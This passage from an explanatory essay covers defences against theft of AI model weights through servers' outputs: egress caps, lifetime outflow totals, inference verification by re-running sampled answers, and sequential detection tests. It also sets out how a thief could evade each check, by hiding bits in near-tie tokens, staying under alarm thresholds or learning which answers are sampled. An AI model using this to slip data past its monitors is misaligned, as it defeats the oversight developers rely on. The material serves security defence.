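Egress limits also can't prevent people from misusing a model where it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used them outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of the problem, after an outside tip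 in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, and an egress limit would have registered only ordinary answers.

### Daily limits and lifetime totals

A daily limit on its own fails if a thief stays below it every day, just as a nuclear plant can miss a slow theft if it checks each month's inventory difference without adding it to earlier ones. Greenblatt's lifetime cap avoids this problem. If the total data the servers ever send out is less than the smallest useful copy of the model, a thief can't steal a useful copy by this route, even with no chance of detection. But a lifetime cap is realistic only for a very large model that produces relatively little output, because a popular service may send out more than the size of its model every day.

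For such a service, the developer can instead keep a lifetime total of unexplained outflow. Suppose record-keeping gaps leave 1 gigabyte a day unexplained, a thief takes another 5 gigabytes a day, and the alarm is set at 250 gigabytes. If the thief starts on the day the model is finished, the total passes 250 gigabytes on day 42, when he has 210 gigabytes, about a fifth of the weights. If he needs only a quarter-size copy, the developer has eight more days to stop him.

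If staff reset the total every 30 days, it never exceeds 180 gigabytes, so the alarm never goes off and the thief has the whole model on day 200. Even without a theft, the ordinary gaps would set off the alarm on day 250, and staff might be tempted to clear it by resetting the total. They should subtract only the data whose purpose they have established, because a reset erases the evidence of a slow theft along with the harmless gaps.

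## Statistical detection of slow leaks in model outputs

A developer can't tell from an egress limit how much of the permitted traffic carries weights hidden in ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a thief could use only 0.5 percent of the traffic if the developer uses inference verification, which involves re-running the model on logged requests.

### Re-running a sample of answers

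A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The sampler's random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines them all. With the same model, request and seed, the sampler should pick the same tokens again.

A developer can use this to check its own servers:

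1. A gateway between the servers and the users logs every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server draws a secret random sample from the log and re-runs the model on it.
3. Software compares the tokens users received with those from the re-run, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

To send anything, the thief has to replace some of the tokens that the model would generate with the seed, and the comparison reveals the replacements. The developer therefore doesn't have to find a hidden message or know how the thief encoded it. Without the seed, the developer could judge only whether the model could plausibly have given an answer, and a model can plausibly answer most questions in many ways. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a companion method in which sharing the seed leaves whoever runs the server almost no freedom to vary the output.

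Checking an answer takes less computation than writing one, because the trusted server can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it token by token. Checking also needs only a small sample. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes are the same whether the service sends a million answers a day or a billion. If a thief uses only one answer in 10,000, the developer must check a hundred times as many answers, but the theft also takes a hundred times as long.

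### Why honest re-runs differ

Honest re-runs don't match perfectly either, because computers round their results as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

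These differences change the answer only where two tokens are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, re-ran honest answers from four open models and found that 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed. Because an answer has hundreds of tokens, 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one mismatch. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs of the same model on the same input matched token for token.

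Like measurement error in nuclear accounting, this noise forces the developer to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can try to stay within that allowance, as Leonid Smirnov did at Podolsk. But the developer knows more about each discrepancy than a nuclear accountant, who can't tell from the books whether missing powder was stolen or is stuck in a pipe. For each mismatched token, the developer can see the margin by which the top token in the re-run led the runner-up. Rounding can easily cause a mismatch when the margin is tiny but rarely does when it is wide. In the four models, honest runs disagreed on roughly 10 to 40 percent of tokens at the smallest margins and on fewer than 0.1 percent at the widest.

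A developer can also reduce the noise itself. Turning off batching would do this, but Gond and colleagues warn that it severely slows the service. The developer could instead rewrite the calculations so that batch size no longer affects their results. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this, "supposedly" with little loss of speed. Without noise, every mismatch would be suspicious, but the developer would still have to re-run answers to find any.

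### How much a thief can hide in the noise

Rinberg and colleagues model this kind of theft as a game. A random string of bits stands in for the weights. A program inside the server has access to the string and writes the answers, while an accomplice outside tries to work out the string from them. A checker receives each answer with its seed and can reject it. The program and accomplice win if the accomplice recovers every bit and the checker rejects nothing. A good checker rarely rejects honest answers and gives the pair hardly more chance of winning than a blind guess would.

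The limit on leakage comes from counting the tokens that the checker would accept. Where it would accept only one, the thief has no choice and conveys nothing. Where it would accept two, his choice conveys at most one bit, and where it would accept four, at most two bits. Adding these up gives a ceiling that applies to any code he might use. As a simplification, Rinberg and colleagues assume that 2 percent of tokens have two acceptable values, which gives an average of about 0.02 bits per token. (One of their stricter bounds, for a thief who can't foresee the random numbers, seems to contain a slip, because its formula gives 0.86 bits with the same inputs. The main result doesn't depend on it.)

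The researchers measured the actual ceiling on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion weights each, using 500 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their checker estimates how likely rounding noise was to produce each token under the logged seed. About 0.1 percent of the largest model's honest tokens got the worst possible rating, so the checker also uses the model's ranking of each token before the random numbers were applied. It labels an unlikely token that ranked near the top "suspicious" and one that ranked lower "dangerous".

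On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was below 0.5 percent of what the tokens could carry without verification, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. The model chooses from about 152,000 tokens, so each could carry about 17 bits without verification, and the ceiling is just under 0.09 bits. Rinberg and colleagues used ordinary requests and left open how much more a thief could leak by choosing the requests himself. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary requests to six models, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker also chose the requests. A theft that would take one day without verification would take more than six months at a 200-fold slowdown, but only two months at 60-fold.

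The checker wrongly flags fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens. The paper's graphs are in percent, so 10⁻² means one token in 10,000, not one in 100. Cankaya and colleagues also read the rate as 10⁻⁴.

Even a false-flag rate of one token in 10,000 produces many false flags at a large service. If a token is about four bytes, a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day sends 250 billion tokens. Re-running one answer in 10,000 would mean checking 25 million tokens and wrongly flagging up to 2,500 of them every day. The security team therefore has to decide how many flags, over what period, justify an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues leave this open because they don't know whether a thief would concentrate the leak in one user's answers, spread it over many users or send it all from one machine.

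### Adding up evidence across answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a sequential test to decide when to raise the alarm. One of them, Keri Warr of Anthropic, also worked on the earlier paper. The test has four steps:

1. The developer collects 250 answers while it trusts the servers. It uses half of them to choose seven margins, from zero, where any mismatch counts, to very wide.
2. It uses the other half to measure how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at or beyond each margin, and sets a cautious upper limit on each rate.
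3. It gives each margin an evidence score, starting at 1. After each checked answer, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the upper limit.
4. It averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

The number λ is like the size of a bet that the servers are leaking. The software sets it using only earlier answers and keeps it at zero unless mismatches so far have been more frequent than the limit.

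Suppose 11 of 125 honest answers, or 9 percent, contain a mismatch beyond a certain margin. Such a small sample could understate the true rate, so the method allows for a rate of up to 20 percent. If a leak then raises the rate to 50 percent, the best bet for that rate multiplies the score by 2.5 for each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.625 for each answer without one. Half the answers are of each kind, so the score grows by a compound average of 25 percent per answer and reaches 200 after about 24 answers.

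If the servers are honest and the true rate is 20 percent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and is never offered a bet in his favour. His chance of ever reaching 200 dollars is at most one in 200, however long he plays and however he varies his bets, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5 percent. The honest sample may also have given too low a limit, which adds at most another 0.5 percent and brings the total chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 percent. Staff can check the score after every answer without increasing this risk, which is why statisticians call the test "anytime-valid".

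The test takes much longer to detect a weak leak. In the same example, ignoring the time the software needs to find the right bet:

| Answers with such a mismatch during the leak | Answers needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 24 |
| 30 percent | about 190 |
| 21 percent | about 17,000 |
| 20 percent or less | No tendency towards an alarm |

A thief whose mismatch rate exceeds the limit by 1 percentage point instead of 10 can send about 90 times as many answers before triggering the alarm. If he leaks a tenth as much in each, he steals about nine times as much in total. A thief who stays below the limit can continue indefinitely. The limit is more than twice the honest rate only because the sample of honest answers is so small. With 12,500 honest answers and the same share of mismatches, the limit would fall from 20 to under 10 percent, leaving him much less room to leak undetected.

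### The test on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested their method against two simulated thieves. One didn't know the seed, so he couldn't predict which token the re-run would produce, and many of his changes fell at wide margins. The other knew the seed and could confine his changes to near ties, where rounding could explain them, but this reduced how much he could send. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers at random from their recorded test answers.

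| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: streams caught within 250 answers, at three leak rates in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007, 46% at 0.018, 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010, 0% at 0.024, 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010, 100% at 0.026, 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007, 0% at 0.017, 0% at 0.030 |

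The test caught the thief without the seed in every stream and flagged no honest streams. The chances of a thief with the seed escaping detection depended heavily on the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They had about three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, including more at wide margins, which made theft harder to detect. This may be because rounding occasionally switches such a model to different parts and changes its scores more than usual, but four models are too few to confirm it.

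The absence of false alarms in 1,000 streams is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the honest streams for a model draw on the same 250 answers. They test different orders and repetitions of those answers, but not new answers. The 1 percent bound is derived mathematically, on the assumption that live requests resemble those in the honest sample. If many customers suddenly started asking for a different kind of text, honest mismatches could become more common and trigger an alarm.

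Rinberg and colleagues' checker did badly in the same test. When set to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, it missed the thief without the seed in every stream, because he used only tokens that the model ranked highly, but it raised an alarm on every honest stream in that part of the test. Against the thief with the seed, it raised alarms on 63 to 100 percent of leaking streams and 98 to 100 percent of honest ones. In the least sensitive case, Llama-3.2-3B at the lowest leak rate, it raised alarms on honest streams more often than on leaking ones.

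The false alarms are to be expected from a rule that reacts to a single token. The 250 honest answers contain between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, depending on the model, so one false flag per 10,000 tokens would produce about 5 to 11 false flags per stream. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose this alarm rule themselves, since the earlier paper doesn't specify one. Comparing the number of flags with the usual number would probably avoid most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't catch a thief whose tokens never count as dangerous.

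### Comparison with the cumulative-sum test

The new test is closely related to the cumulative-sum test that nuclear plants use on inventory differences. It multiplies scores, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so both tests keep a running total of evidence that would be too weak by itself. The main difference is that the new test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A cumulative-sum test will eventually raise one if it runs long enough, and the operator can only choose how many years that takes on average.

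But the new test may react much more slowly to a theft that starts late, because it bases its bets on all earlier answers. A long honest period doesn't delay the cumulative sum, which resets to zero whenever it would go negative. Suppose that in the example with the 20 percent limit, the service sends 10,000 honest answers, of which 9 percent contain a mismatch, before a leak raises the rate to 50 percent. The overall rate passes 20 percent only after about 3,700 more answers, and until then the software bets nothing and the score doesn't grow. If the leak had been there from the start, the alarm would have come after about 24 answers. The 6 to 14 answers in the experiment also apply to a leak that starts when monitoring does.

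A developer can avoid much of this delay by starting a new test every week. If it sets each weekly alarm at 10,000 instead of 200, the false-alarm risk from the scores is 0.01 percent per test, or at most 0.5 percent over 50 weeks. Because the score grows by multiplication, the higher threshold only increases the number of answers needed to detect the example leak from 24 to about 41. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention that other researchers have used restarted versions of the same method to build tests for sudden changes.

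The developer can also run a separate test for each of 10,000 servers and keep the combined risk of a false alarm at 0.5 percent by setting each alarm threshold at 2 million. An affected server would need to send about 65 checked answers to trigger its alarm, which would show the security team which machine to isolate. The developer would still need a test on all the answers together, in case each server leaks too little to trigger its own alarm.

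### Stealing weights or a key at the same leak rate

A leak too slow for stealing weights may still let a thief steal a password or an encryption key within minutes, because one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits and a strong encryption key is only 256. In the table, the service sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day at four bytes per token. The cluster, an example from Cankaya and colleagues, has 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The example assumes that the thief controls every answer.

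| Bits leaked per token | Tokens needed for 1 terabyte | Time for the service | Time for the full cluster | Tokens needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 × 10¹³ | 320 days | 2.3 days | 2,560 |
| 0.03 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 years | 7.7 days | about 8,500 |
| 0.007 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 12.5 years | 33 days | about 37,000 |

The top row is close to the ceiling that Rinberg and colleagues measured on the 30-billion-parameter model. They estimate 200 days to leak a terabyte, compared with 320 days here, because they calculate the leak as 0.5 percent of the traffic in bytes. That is accurate if each token takes up about two bytes (17 bits), but a token of ordinary text takes up about four.

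The middle row matches the fastest leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B that the new test failed to catch. Such a leak could take three years or eight days to copy the weights, depending on how many tokens leave. The cluster would send about 138 terabytes of text a day, so a developer could rule out the eight-day theft by capping outflow at one terabyte a day. Verification and an egress limit work best together, because verification limits how much each token can carry and the egress limit restricts how many tokens leave.

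Neither protects a key. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief can send a key in about 30 answers of the length tested, far fewer than the 250 that failed to set off the alarm. A leak may succeed even if the test catches it. For Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, the median alarm came after 85 answers, by which time the thief could have sent about 980 bits, or nearly four keys. If the developer re-runs only one answer in 10,000, the thief could send about 1.2 megabytes before the median alarm, which is many thousands of keys but only about a millionth of a one-terabyte model.

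These rates are theoretical, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calculated how much data the tokens could carry but didn't transmit any. Their method also requires the thief's accomplice to have probabilities that several large developers' interfaces have stopped providing or never provided. Without them, the thief would have to use a slower method.

An encryption key may matter as much as the weights. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only its key, which reduces his remaining goal quantity from a terabyte to 256 bits. Changing the key protects later backups but not the copy he already has. Developers can't count on detecting a leak that small, so they have to keep such keys off the servers that answer users.

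### What an insider could break

Inference verification depends on systems that the thief doesn't control, and on the developer having measured honest noise before he arrived.

| What the developer relies on | Who could break it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The log matches what users received | Someone who runs the gateway or can edit the log | The re-run matches the log, but users received something else |
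| The trusted server works correctly | Someone who can change its software or alarm level | The alarm doesn't sound |
| The random sample is secret | Someone who can see or influence the selection | He puts stolen data only in answers that nobody checks |
| The thief can't choose the seeds | Someone who controls the random numbers | Altered answers can look honest |
| The servers were clean during calibration | Someone who was already leaking data | The method counts his leak as normal noise |
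| Data leaves only through answers | Someone with a disk or another connection | His theft never meets the check |

Sampling gives almost no protection against an insider who can predict which answers will be checked. If the developer re-runs one answer in 10,000, a thief who knows which ones can leak data freely through the other 99.99 percent, and the 200-day theft could again take about a day. If he runs both the gateway and the trusted server, he is in the same position as a nuclear storekeeper who both weighs the material and keeps the accounts. Giving these jobs to different people is at least as important as improving the statistics.

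Keeping the seed secret would help a great deal, because the test easily caught a thief who didn't have it. But the answering server normally needs the seed to choose its tokens. The developer could hide it only by running the sampler on a separate machine or by revealing the random numbers after the server has committed to its choice. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed stays secret once a thief has full control, so developers should base their plans on the less favourable results.

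The trusted server also needs protection, because it holds another copy of the weights. It can have a much stricter egress limit than the servers that answer users, since it only has to report its verdicts. If it sends one bit for each of a million checked answers a day, leaking a terabyte would take about 22,000 years. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several such servers under independent teams, so that an insider would have to compromise all of them.

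Cankaya and colleagues address falsified logs with a system for checking agreements between states, a problem they compare to an insider threat. Optical splitters copy the traffic on every cable that leaves the data centre, and separate devices compute a short code from each group of data packets. An auditor can later demand the data behind any code, and an altered log won't match the code. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one 96 percent of the time. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes a similar scheme of random challenges, in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

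Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the server that does the re-run. *Seal, Then Sample* describes software that divided a computation by a model with 70 billion weights into 163 chunks and produced a proof for a sample of five. An ordinary processor checked that proof in 46 seconds without the weights. Because the proof doesn't cover the other chunks, it doesn't establish that the model computed the whole answer correctly. Computing the answer and proving even those five chunks took about 13.9 hours, so one machine could handle fewer than two answers a day. For now, developers that want to check thousands of answers need a server they can trust.

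Linwei Ding uploaded documents from Google to his own cloud account, which even perfect verification of a model's outputs wouldn't have caught. The developer has to separately limit and record traffic on connections that don't carry those outputs.
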